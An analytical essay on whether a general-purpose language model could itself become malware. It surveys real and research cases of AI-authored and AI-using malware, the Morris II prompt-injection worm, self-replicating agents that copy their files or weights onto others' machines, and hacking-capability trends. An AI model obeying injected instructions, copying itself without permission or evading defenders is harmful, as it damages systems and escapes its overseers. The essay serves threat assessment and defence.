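# Whether a general-purpose language model could itself become malware

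## Malware, language models and the question

Malware, which includes viruses, worms, spyware and ransomware, is software that harms a computer, its data or its users without the users' consent. For most of its history, malware has been a fixed program that a person writes and releases, and that then does only what its code specifies. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can by contrast write code, read an error message and try another approach, and nobody needs to specify in advance which machine it will encounter. Security researchers first asked whether such a model could help a person write malware. That led to the stranger question of whether the model could itself be the malware.

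### What the glossaries require

NIST, the US standards institute, has no single definition of malware. It collects about a dozen wordings from its own publications and other government documents, and in the preface to its *Glossary* it asks readers not to treat the entries as "official" or "preferred". The wordings differ on whether somebody must have meant harm, which matters a good deal for language models.

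Most definitions of malware include intent. NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program with the intent to destroy data, run intrusive programs or otherwise compromise the victim's system. An international standard, ISO/IEC 27032, also requires "malicious intent" in the design. But the *Malware* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, gives both the ISO definition and a US government one that omits intent. Under the US government definition, software is malware if it compromises the operation of a system by doing something unauthorized.

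A model that a company trained to answer questions and write ordinary software is not malware by the ISO wording, whatever it goes on to do, because nobody designed it for harm. By the US government's wording, it becomes malware once it runs on a stranger's server without permission and interferes with the server's work. The most common wording in NIST's collection falls somewhere between the two, and covers software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" with harmful effects. That wording doesn't specify whose intention counts. The company had no such intention, but a criminal who installs the model on stolen machines does. If nobody intended the unauthorized process, because the model misread an innocent task, it is unclear whether the model counts as malware under this wording.

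Older malware raised the same difficulty. In 2003 a worm named Welchia entered Windows computers through a flaw that another worm, Blaster, was already exploiting, then installed Microsoft's repair for the flaw. Its author may have meant well, but the worm also restarted machines and flooded networks with traffic, all without the owners' consent. Security specialists still class Welchia as malware, which seems right. Malware, then, is software made or used to harm a computer, its data or its users without their consent. A general-purpose model can meet this definition if it is used to cause such harm, even if it was not made to.

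Names for kinds of malware mostly describe how it spreads. A virus, as NIST described it in a 2005 bulletin, inserts copies of itself into other programs or data files, so it needs a host, whereas a worm does not. The US government's definition of a worm, which the IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry reproduces, is a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program" that spreads over networks, and the definition makes no reference to anyone's purpose. The term "self-contained" is awkward for language models, because a worm that carried only instructions and consulted a model on a company's servers at every step would not contain its most important part.

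An attacker may end up with a botnet, which NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary of cybersecurity, defines as a collection of computers compromised by malicious code and controlled across a network. The controller, or "bot master", sends the orders from elsewhere, so an ordinary botnet divides the work among many machines but centralises the decisions.

### Two worms of 2017

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. From each newly infected computer, it searched the network for other machines that answered requests in an old version of Windows' file-sharing protocol, as TechTarget's *computer worm* article describes. It used one exploit (code that turns a flaw into access) to copy itself onto those with a particular flaw, then encrypted the owners' files and demanded a ransom. It spread from machine to machine without anyone having to do anything. Within days it had reached more than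 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, including computers in British hospitals.

Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw two months earlier. WannaCry could not break into a patched computer, and it had no means of looking for another way in. Every copy also ran the same routine, which checked a web address before starting its attack and shut down if the address answered. This allowed one British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, to slow the worldwide outbreak by registering the address, which shut down the copies that could reach it.

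NotPetya followed on 27 June. It reached its first victims through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program and then spread inside company networks, partly through the same Windows flaw. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their data even if they paid. Patching was not a complete defence, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others. One unpatched computer could therefore lead to the infection of many patched ones if it held an administrator's password. Still, the attackers had settled NotPetya's methods before they released it, so defenders who had studied one copy knew what every other copy would do.

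A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attack begins. The flaw that WannaCry used was no longer a zero-day by May 2017; the worm spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch. A hardened target is a system that its owners have patched, monitored and configured to resist attack. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend such measures, along with antivirus software and firewalls, but say that malware incidents will still occur however rigorous the precautions. Many systems have not been hardened at all, and a worm can spread if there are enough of them.

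### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. It does this using its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has about 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would fill about 350 gigabytes, while the WannaCry worm took up only a few megabytes.

A model's weights do nothing until somebody loads them into memory and runs the calculations that produce output, a process called inference. For a large model, this takes expensive hardware. Whoever has the weights and the hardware can run the model, so it matters a great deal whether a developer releases the weights. Anyone can download, alter and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on the company's machines and customers send in requests,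 so the company can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. These controls are little use if an attacker has stolen the weights, or is using someone else's account and has not yet been noticed.

A model that only returns text to a reader cannot break into anything. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools that let it act over many steps. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that provides its tools, memory and instructions. Typically, the model produces a command, the harness runs it on a computer and returns the result as text, and the model uses that text to produce the next command. Developers treat the model and the harness as separate products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, the developer, tested its model's hacking ability with the public version of a harness named Mirror, which the company had not tuned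 for cybersecurity. A test of an agent measures the model and the harness together, so the same model might score higher with a different harness.

A working system that includes a model, a harness and somewhere to run them could be a worm, but a file of weights alone is not one. The phrase "the model is the malware" is therefore shorthand for the whole system.

### The question

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for a ransomware program and gets one. The program is ordinary malware. Its methods are fixed when it is released, and defenders can study it as they studied WannaCry. The model was a tool for writing the ransomware, which would keep working even if the company behind the chatbot switched the model off the next day.

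Suppose instead that the model runs during the attack. The system reaches a machine, lists the installed software, picks a method that suits it, writes the code that method needs and launches the next attempt from there. A patch then removes only one of the methods the model could pick, and nobody has listed the others in advance. Switching the model off removes the part of the attack that chooses what to do. This second arrangement is the one in dispute. The question is whether a general-purpose model, which its makers never meant as a weapon, could fill the role that a purpose-built program filled in 2017.

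Whether a general-purpose language model could itself become malware is unsettled. WannaCry did enormous damage without any intelligence, and it spread so fast partly because it was small and simple. A system containing a model is large and slow by comparison. It has to find hardware that can run the model, or a connection to a model running elsewhere, and either could reveal it. Hacking skill is only one of the things it would need, and something would also have to start it.

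### How the worry began

Fernick (2021) asked a more modest version of the question, whether GPT-3 or its successors could write exploits, in *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3*, a post for the security firm NCC Group. Fernick's answer was "we don't know". Fernick presented the post as purely theoretical, with no working demonstration, and argued that the possibility deserved research.

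Some of the grounds for suspicion were stronger than others. GPT-3 could write working code, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so, and it could turn an English description into a database query or a command. Its training text included encyclopedia articles that explain common kinds of software flaw, often with sample code. These were good reasons to look further. Fernick also inferred a capacity for abstract reasoning from OpenAI's image research, where one system had drawn an armchair in the style of an avocado and another contained artificial neurons that responded to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. This was weaker evidence, because those abilities are very different from finding a flaw in a server.

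Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code, provided firmer evidence. It solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems. A version with further training solved 37.7% with one attempt at each problem, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts, of which only one had to be correct. The hundred-attempt test roughly matches the situation of an attacker who can test attempts easily and in private. The analogy is weaker on a live network, where failures leave traces. OpenAI's researchers judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, and Fernick's post does not contradict that judgment about the models of that year.

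Two of Fernick's points look more important now than they did then. The first was that GPT-3 sometimes matched or beat models that specialists had adapted to a single subject, which suggested that dangerous skill might arrive without anyone setting out to build it. Fernick therefore tied the question to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level competence across most kinds of intellectual work, and proposed that people could anticipate its security risks by studying the language models they already had. Fernick also asked whether models were learning from malware collections and published exploits. At least one developer, Reflection, now tries to prevent this, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing exploit collections and malware source code from the training data. In Fernick's post, however, the attacker is still a person who uses code supplied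 by the model.

Two and a half years later, Mercer and Watson (2024) asked in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a paper for the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre CETaS, whether generative AI could on its own create novel malware that exploits unknown flaws and evades the best defences. They concluded that it could not yet create even working malware independently. Effective malware relies on vulnerabilities, which they believed the models of 2024 could not find or exploit by themselves. It also has to balance stealth against function, which they thought required tactical foresight that the models lacked. They did not expect training data to provide what the models lacked soon, because the best exploits sell for as much as $7 million and their owners do not publish them.

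Mercer and Watson had to address a contrary result from April 2024, when Richard Fang and colleagues reported that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when given the public description of each. Mercer and Watson were doubtful because the agents could search the web and a critic had found public exploits for eleven of the flaws, so the agents might have looked up the answers. This is a fair objection to a claim about what the model could invent, but it is less reassuring about malware, since a worm that looks up a published exploit and uses it correctly can still break in.

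The paper's other main piece of evidence was that detections of novel malware had not noticeably risen since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Detections reflect what attackers released and defenders caught, not what a model could do. By the paper's figures, three quarters of the intrusions detected in the previous year involved no malware. Stolen passwords and deception paid better, so criminals had little reason to test the models' limits. Later experiments have superseded the judgement that generative AI cannot produce working malware by itself. One was a University of Toronto worm in June 2026 that used a language model to choose its attacks.

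Mercer and Watson's chapter on the future has lasted better. They expected AI to move out of large data centres and on to ordinary devices, and they thought this might bring malware in the form of a "malicious autonomous agent, able to devise its own plans". The model would then be part of the malware the attacker releases, rather than a tool for writing it. Such an agent could choose what to steal according to what it found. It would not have to contact its controller for instructions, so defenders who look for that traffic would lose one of their better clues. Mercer and Watson thought it would also erode confidence in air-gapped networks, which are physically separated from all others, because malware that can plan for itself does not need an outside connection.

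## Four ways a model can be involved in malware

The label "AI malware" covers four arrangements that have little in common. A model can be the author of malware, when a criminal uses it to write a program. It can be a component, when malware sends it requests while running. It can be a host, when a message gets it to pass that message on, much as a cell copies a virus. Or the model itself can spread, which is the arrangement closest to the planning agent that Mercer and Watson expected.

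Three questions help distinguish these roles: what moves from machine to machine, who chooses the next step of the attack, and what remains if someone cuts off access to the model. The last question matters a good deal in practice because a company such as Google or OpenAI can close an account at once, while cleaning thousands of infected computers takes a long time.

### The model as author

VoidLink is a malware framework, a set of connected tools for hiding on a computer and exploring the cloud services around it. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) uses files that the developer left in an open directory on a server to reconstruct how the framework was built. The researchers concluded that one of these files, a plan for three teams of programmers, described teams that did not exist. The plan included coding standards, progress reports and a timetable of about thirty weeks, which suggested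 a well-funded organisation. But the earliest planning document dates from 27 November 2025, and a test record from 4 December, a week later, shows a working program of more than 88,000 lines. One person had probably asked an AI coding assistant to write the plan and then carry it out stage by stage.

To check this, the researchers gave the leaked specifications to a model in the same coding software, and it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because human programmers would also write similar code from specifications detailed enough to fix its layout. The dates are more convincing, because a real team with thirty weeks of work ahead of it would not have had a working version after one week.

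The finished VoidLink program does not depend on a model. It is ordinary software that runs on a victim's machine, and its operator directs it by sending commands from a server. If the company behind the coding assistant had closed the developer's account in mid-December, the developer would have lost help with the next version, but the existing one would have kept working. Check Point Research therefore stops short of calling VoidLink a fully AI-orchestrated attack.

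The model gave the developer uplift, the improvement over what a human attacker could do without the model. The uplift was probably large, and nobody can tell how common such cases are. Check Point's researchers learned how VoidLink was made only because its developer was careless with the files.

### The model as a component

Malware that includes a model as a component has to query the model while running. Most such programs do this through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters tied to an account.

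The oldest known example is probably MalTerminal. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how their team at the security company SentinelOne found it. They searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, for API keys and for instructions addressed to language models. The search turned up more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys, though most were accidental leaks in harmless software, as Paganini (2025) notes in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

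The user of MalTerminal chooses between ransomware and a reverse shell, which is a connection that lets an attacker type commands on someone else's machine, and the program then has OpenAI's GPT-4 write the code. Researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025) gave the program an early date because it calls an OpenAI address that the company deprecated in November 2023. They found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. The model decides little because a person picks the type of attack, but the program can't produce the attack code without GPT-4.

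PROMPTFLUX, a program that Google's analysts identified in June 2025, uses a model to disguise itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes several versions. The program asks Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus software will not recognise, and one version requests a complete rewrite every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but it copies only a script. Gemini stays on Google's servers and plays no part in deciding where the script goes, so PROMPTFLUX is not an AI worm, which would use a language model to choose how to attack each new machine. The program was unfinished. Its author had disabled the self-modification function in one sample, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google then disabled the accounts and other assets behind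 it.

PromptLock relies more heavily on a model, carrying written instructions for it in place of most of the attack code. At each stage, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b writes a short program, which PromptLock runs on the victim's machine. The Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock on 27 August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. A week later, ESET added that the samples closely resembled a university's research prototype, and NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that researchers at the engineering school had made it. ESET had not seen PromptLock in any real attack.

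*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could run a ransomware attack without a human operator. The system surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes the ransom note. Open-weight models produced working code and kept the process going in personal, corporate and industrial settings, although they refused a few of the tasks. However, the experiments began with the program already on the victim's machine and explicitly excluded spreading across a network. They tested what a model can direct inside one computer, which is only part of what a worm has to do.

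One program in this group, PROMPTSTEAL, has been used in real attacks. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, using it against Ukraine, whose computer emergency team calls it LameHug. The program prompts Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model on the Hugging Face platform, for commands that collect documents and system information, then runs whatever the model returns. GTIG said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations.

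How much of the malware still works after a provider cuts off access depends on where the model runs. MalTerminal and PROMPTFLUX need a company's servers. PromptLock can use a copy of gpt-oss-20b on a machine that the attacker controls, which leaves no account for a company to close. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that Google's team was closely watching PROMPTSTEAL's use of an open model, and the possibility of running such a model privately is the obvious reason to do so. PROMPTSTEAL itself gained little from using an open model, because it still reached Qwen through somebody else's service.

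### How much the model adds

*From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, the security company xorlab's write-up of a talk at the 2025 Black Hat Europe conference, distinguishes AI-generated malware, which needs no model once it is finished, from AI-powered malware, which uses one as it runs. Candid Wüest, the xorlab researcher who gave the talk, thinks that neither role has changed much so far.

Wüest calls AI-generated malware "more of the same". Toolkits and rented malware had already made malware available to people who could not program, so models lowered a barrier that was already low. The testing organisation AV-Test was still counting about 7 million new samples a month, with no surge, and Wüest had seen no AI-generated sample that used a truly new technique to evade detection.

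VoidLink became public shortly afterwards and weakens part of this case, because a monthly count of samples would not show one person doing work that used to take several teams. It does less to weaken Wüest's point about techniques, since Check Point was alarmed by VoidLink's quality and the speed of its development rather than by any new method of attack.

Wüest is more critical of AI-powered malware. PROMPTSTEAL's developers had set the model to give highly predictable answers, and in 99% of cases the commands came out identical. Security software could therefore look for them as it would for any fixed code, whereas in theory the commands should differ on each run and make the malware difficult to recognise. All 283 of the API keys inside PROMPTSTEAL have since stopped working. In PromptLock, Wüest points to instructions so detailed that they "hand-hold" the model.

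ESET had described the same program as one that "autonomously determines" whether to steal or encrypt data. The two readings are compatible, because the researchers fixed the stages of the attack and the list of possible attacks, and the model chose within those limits. Its choices can fairly be called autonomous, but choosing from a short list requires much less autonomy than deciding what to attack.

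The model also has drawbacks for an attacker. A 13-gigabyte download on an ordinary laptop would look suspicious, and so would a series of requests to an outside model. Ransomware has to encrypt files regardless of who or what wrote the code, and security software already watches for that behaviour. SC Media's *BSides LV* reports that Wüest, in another talk, similarly judged AI-powered malware possible but not very practical because it does nothing new.

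Wüest and his colleagues built a more ambitious prototype, Yutani Loop, in which one agent plans an attack and others research the methods, write the code and run it. This lets the system change course when security software stops part of the attack. About 20% of the generated code did not work. The agents sometimes searched endlessly for a Bitcoin wallet that did not exist, and when the system varied its method of staying on a machine, the changes set off alarms. Better models would probably write better code than those of 2025, but the alarms may be a more lasting problem, because a system that tries many things gives defenders many chances to notice it, however capable the model is.

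### The model as host

An attacker can also use models that the victims already run. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this with a self-copying message named Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

Morris II targets email assistants that store incoming mail and look up relevant messages when they draft a new one. The model receives the stored mail and the user's request together as text, and it may treat a sentence in the mail as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Morris II message contained instructions to copy the message into the new email and add private information from the user's other mail. When that email reached a similar assistant, the process could repeat.

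Cohen and colleagues ran their tests in a laboratory, on an assistant they had written and supplied with old emails from the energy company Enron. A compromised assistant compromised a new one about once in every five emails it generated. They also built a filter that compares the model's input with its output, since a self-copying message has to appear in both. The filter caught every copy in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

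*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as proof that such a worm is feasible, which is different from finding one spreading on public email systems. The recipient did not have to click on anything, but the assistant had to store the message, retrieve it and act on it automatically. The worm would have more difficulty spreading through an assistant that waits for a person to check each draft.

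Later experiments have gone beyond email. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spread between different agent frameworks in production use through the agents' stored files. It spread in chains of three hops with no human involvement. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveys 36 incidents, including researchers' demonstrations, and treats the malicious text itself as the malware. The attacker could keep directing the model through text alone in only two of the 36. In some of the others, the text only gave the attacker initial access, and conventional malware carried out the rest of the attack.

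The model in a Morris II attack belongs to the victim and does a job that its owner wants done. It is no more malware than Windows was when WannaCry ran on it. The attack spreads as a text that the attacker wrote, with the steps set out in advance. If the victims switch off their assistants, the text stays in their mailboxes and does nothing until another assistant reads it.

The case is different when the text describes an agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became very popular in early 2026, stores what is distinctive about an agent in a few text files. They total about 50 kilobytes, which is far smaller than WannaCry and about a seven-millionth the size of GPT-3's weights. The rest of the software is free to download. To copy itself, an agent has to put its files on another server, start OpenClaw there and connect it to a model. An agent that spread this way would be a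 personality self-replicator.

Copying can be harmless, as when an owner asks an agent to set up a second copy on a rented server. An agent that put copies on other people's machines without permission, or used its copies to run frauds, would be malware. The UK's AI Security Institute described this kind of threat in April 2025, in a set of tests for self-copying. The name "personality self-replicator" followed in early 2026, after OpenClaw became popular. At that point the threat was still hypothetical, and it was very uncertain how reliably OpenClaw agents could carry out long tasks.

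Unlike the Morris II message, the files do not have to spell out the steps. They give the agent a character and something like goals, and the model works out how to reach another server and what to do if an attempt fails. The agent can also keep running if it loses access to one company's model, because its files can work with another. Such an agent is an API-based replicator, a self-copying AI system that spreads its instructions and harness but rents or steals access to a model that a company hosts.

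This dependence gives defenders several ways to intervene. The hosting company can shut down the server, the model's provider can refuse the requests, and a payment company can block payment for both. These measures work best while there are few copies. If the files changed from copy to copy, versions that spread more successfully would become more common, even if nobody had designed them to spread better.

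### The model as the thing that spreads

A personality self-replicator relies on a model that stays on somebody else's computer, whereas a weight-based replicator copies a model's weights to the machines it takes over and runs them there. The copied weights could be those of the model that began the attack or of a smaller model used in its place.

The University of Toronto worm of June 2026 is the closest thing to a test of this role. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) contrasts the fixed logic of earlier worms with this worm's "generated logic", in which a model works out an attack for each target from what it finds there. The researchers ran the worm in a closed virtual network with a locally hosted model, so it did not depend on an account that an AI company could close.

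| Role | What moves between machines | Who chooses the next step | What is left without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author (VoidLink) | An ordinary program | The operator | A working program |
| Component (MalTerminal, PromptLock, PROMPTFLUX) | A program, if anything | Mostly the program's author or user | A program without the code it needs from the model |
| Host of a message (Morris II) | A text | The attacker who wrote the text | Inactive text in mailboxes |
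| Host of a character (personality self-replicator) | Text files of about 50 KB | The model | Files that another model can use |
| The thing that spreads (weight-based replicator) | The harness and a model's weights | The model | Inactive software, but no company can switch off every copy |

Only the personality self-replicator and the weight-based replicator rely on a model to spread, as WannaCry relied on its own code in 2017. Malware does not have to spread, and PromptLock would certainly be malware in a criminal's hands. But an attacker could replace PROMPTSTEAL's model with a fixed list of commands and lose very little, as the 99% figure suggests. A personality self-replicator, by contrast, needs its model to decide where to spread and how.

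The boundary is not sharp. Yutani Loop leaves far more to its agents than PromptLock does, and it would belong with the replicators if it could spread. Calling the model malware is also a little odd when a personality self-replicator sends its requests to a company's servers, because the same weights are answering ordinary customers at the same time. This problem doesn't arise with a weight-based replicator, because the copy of the model on a compromised machine is used only by the replicator.

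### The argument for a threat

A system can fit one of these descriptions and still be hopeless at spreading. The case for thinking that a general-purpose model would make dangerous malware needs four premises:

1. A generally capable model would have an intruder's skills.
2. It could copy and run itself, or a stand-in, on seized machines.
3. Something would set it going.
4. Defenders could not remove it quickly.

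Therefore, a generally capable model would be a malware threat.

Evidence for one premise does little to support the others. A model might be able to break into almost any server but never seize a machine with enough memory to run it. It would then be a powerful tool for a human attacker but could not become a weight-based replicator. A model might also have the skills and the hardware but never receive, or form, a reason to use them. The premise about removal depends heavily on what "quickly" means. WannaCry spread around the world within days, so a defence that took weeks to organise would have come too late for most of its victims.

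The argument also assumes more skill than a worm needs to cause harm. WannaCry needed only unpatched machines to do its damage, and an AI worm with modest skills could do the same. Showing that current models fail against hardened targets would therefore weaken the first premise without eliminating the threat.

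## Whether general capability brings hacking ability with it

The premise that a generally capable model would have hacking skills is hard to test without an agreed definition of "generally capable". General capability is competence across most kinds of intellectual work, but researchers measure it in several ways, which can give different results for the same model.

### What counts as general capability

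The simplest way to measure general capability is to combine many test scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, and uses at least four scores for each model. ECI scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The index can rank models, but it has no threshold at which a model counts as generally capable.

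The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that requires a system to match professionals across occupations. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, uses a standard based on tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for "Exceptional AGI", a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

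The definition of general capability can determine in advance whether the premise is true. Companies pay people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, so a model that matched professionals in every desk job would be able to hack by definition. The premise would then be true but uninformative. DeepMind's "wide range" of tasks could include hacking or leave it out. Evidence could count against the premise only if the index is used to define general capability.

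GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how far the measures can diverge. Epoch AI gives it an index score of 156.2, the highest of any model up to that date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that it equalled or beat professionals' work 70.9% of the time on GDPval, a test of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, though most jobs also include tasks that are not well specified. But on a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, the model scored 64.7%, lower than the human score of about 72%.

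OpenAI's risk ratings for GPT‑5.3‑Codex also differ by field. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats the model as having "High" capability in biology and, as a precaution, in cybersecurity, but not in improving AI systems.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, splits general capability into four skills and places groups of people on the same scales. In late August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, about level with a skilled generalist in agentic work, and still below experts at abstract puzzles. The positions of the human groups are uncertain, because only 6% of the possible test results exist and four of the ten runs of the statistical model put those groups in different positions. But the split is useful here because an intrusion is a long task carried out with tools, and a lead in scientific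 knowledge is little help with such a task.

### The skills in an intrusion

Breaking into a system takes at least four skills: reading code to find a flaw, writing code that exploits it, planning the steps, and recovering when a step fails. Ordinary software work uses all four, so a model trained to program well might learn them without anyone teaching it to hack.

General capability seems to largely bring with it the ability to find flaws by reading code, since a programmer who checks a colleague's work looks for many of the same mistakes as an attacker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. One piece of evidence is a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models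 can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This evidence is fairly weak, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Better evidence comes from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Either the earlier tools had found nearly everything it could find, or years of human auditing had left little for any model.

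Writing an exploit differs from ordinary programming because the code has to make someone else's software do what its designers tried to prevent, and a small error usually ruins it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never wrote a working exploit by itself, although it was good at finding and fixing flaws. Yet Epoch AI's index of general capability puts Opus 4.6 at 155.0, little more than a point below GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day. A model could therefore be among the best in general capability, and be competent at repairing software, while almost never managing to exploit it by itself.

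In a browser test, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Within about two months, Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same test. If hacking skill does come with general ability, it seems to appear late and then improve quickly, so one model's failure is weak evidence about what its successor will do.

Planning and recovery are harder to isolate, but two accounts suggest what changed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, used an earlier model to study a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. He asked the model to analyse the repair and then tried many more prompts, but neither approach worked. He then led the model through a security researcher's routine, including setting up a test copy and feeding it malformed input. Within a week, this turned up previously unknown flaws. The model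 did much of the work, but MacPherson decided when to give up on one approach and what to try next. Four months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

These are anecdotes from companies that sell the models, and the targets were different. They fit the view that planning and recovery come with general progress, since a model needs both to finish a long programming job unattended. Stealth may be an exception, because ordinary programming work gives a model little practice at hiding from security staff. No one was guarding the target in either account.

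### Whether developers trained for it

Developers know what they trained their models to do, and their statements mostly support the idea that general capability brings hacking ability with it. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that general improvements "also translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". It reported three jumps in a row on one hacking test, each with a new model built for programming. Two months later, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", which implies that the earlier jumps happened without such direct training.

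OpenAI's figures also allow a rough check on what direct training adds. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 67.7% to 77.6%, while the score on the occupational test did not change. Scores also rose from 62.2% to 77.3% on a test of command-line work and from 37.9% to 64.7% on the desktop test. The new training may have contributed to the gain in hacking, but the model's large improvement at operating computers in general could explain that gain by itself.

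Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is more explicit. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", Carlini and colleagues write, and they attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post from four days later, suggests instead that the cyber gains probably came mainly from explicit and serious reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, rather than from a research breakthrough or a larger training run.

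The post offers this as a suspicion, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing what Anthropic rewarded. The two accounts may also overlap. If Anthropic rewarded the model for finding and repairing bugs, a critic could call that training for cyber skill and the company could call it training in code. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the improvements that make a model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. A developer who wants to sell a model that programs well may therefore be unable to keep it from learning to hack.

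A developer can still give customers more general capability without more hacking ability. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the highest score, 162.5, in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. But Anthropic reports that it performs about as well on hacking tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because filters detect such requests and pass them to that model. The filters would hinder a replicator that uses the model through an API, but not someone who had stolen the weights.

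### Two rates of progress

If hacking ability came with general capability, the two should rise together. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen in a fairly straight line. Epoch puts the increase at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human expert would take. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI uses a reliability of 80% and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the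 rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

If a hacking time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 for one of 4.7 months. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* converts time horizons to that scale. A horizon that keeps doubling at the same rate is therefore compatible with a general capability index that gains 14 points every year. If the doubling time shortened while the index kept rising at the same pace, hacking ability would be rising faster than general capability.

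The AISI figures point that way, but they are less solid than they look. They come from only a few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. By the spring of 2026 the tests had also become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. The suite therefore can't show how far above the trend Mythos Preview is, and AISI does not claim to know whether a faster trend has begun. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimates slightly slower growth, with offensive cyber capability doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

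Epoch AI's own cyber index, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, shows a similar break. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the uncertainty is large (a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. The frontier on Epoch's general capability index stayed on trend over the same period. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mythos Preview is not among the models that set records on the general index, so the two trends rest on partly different models.

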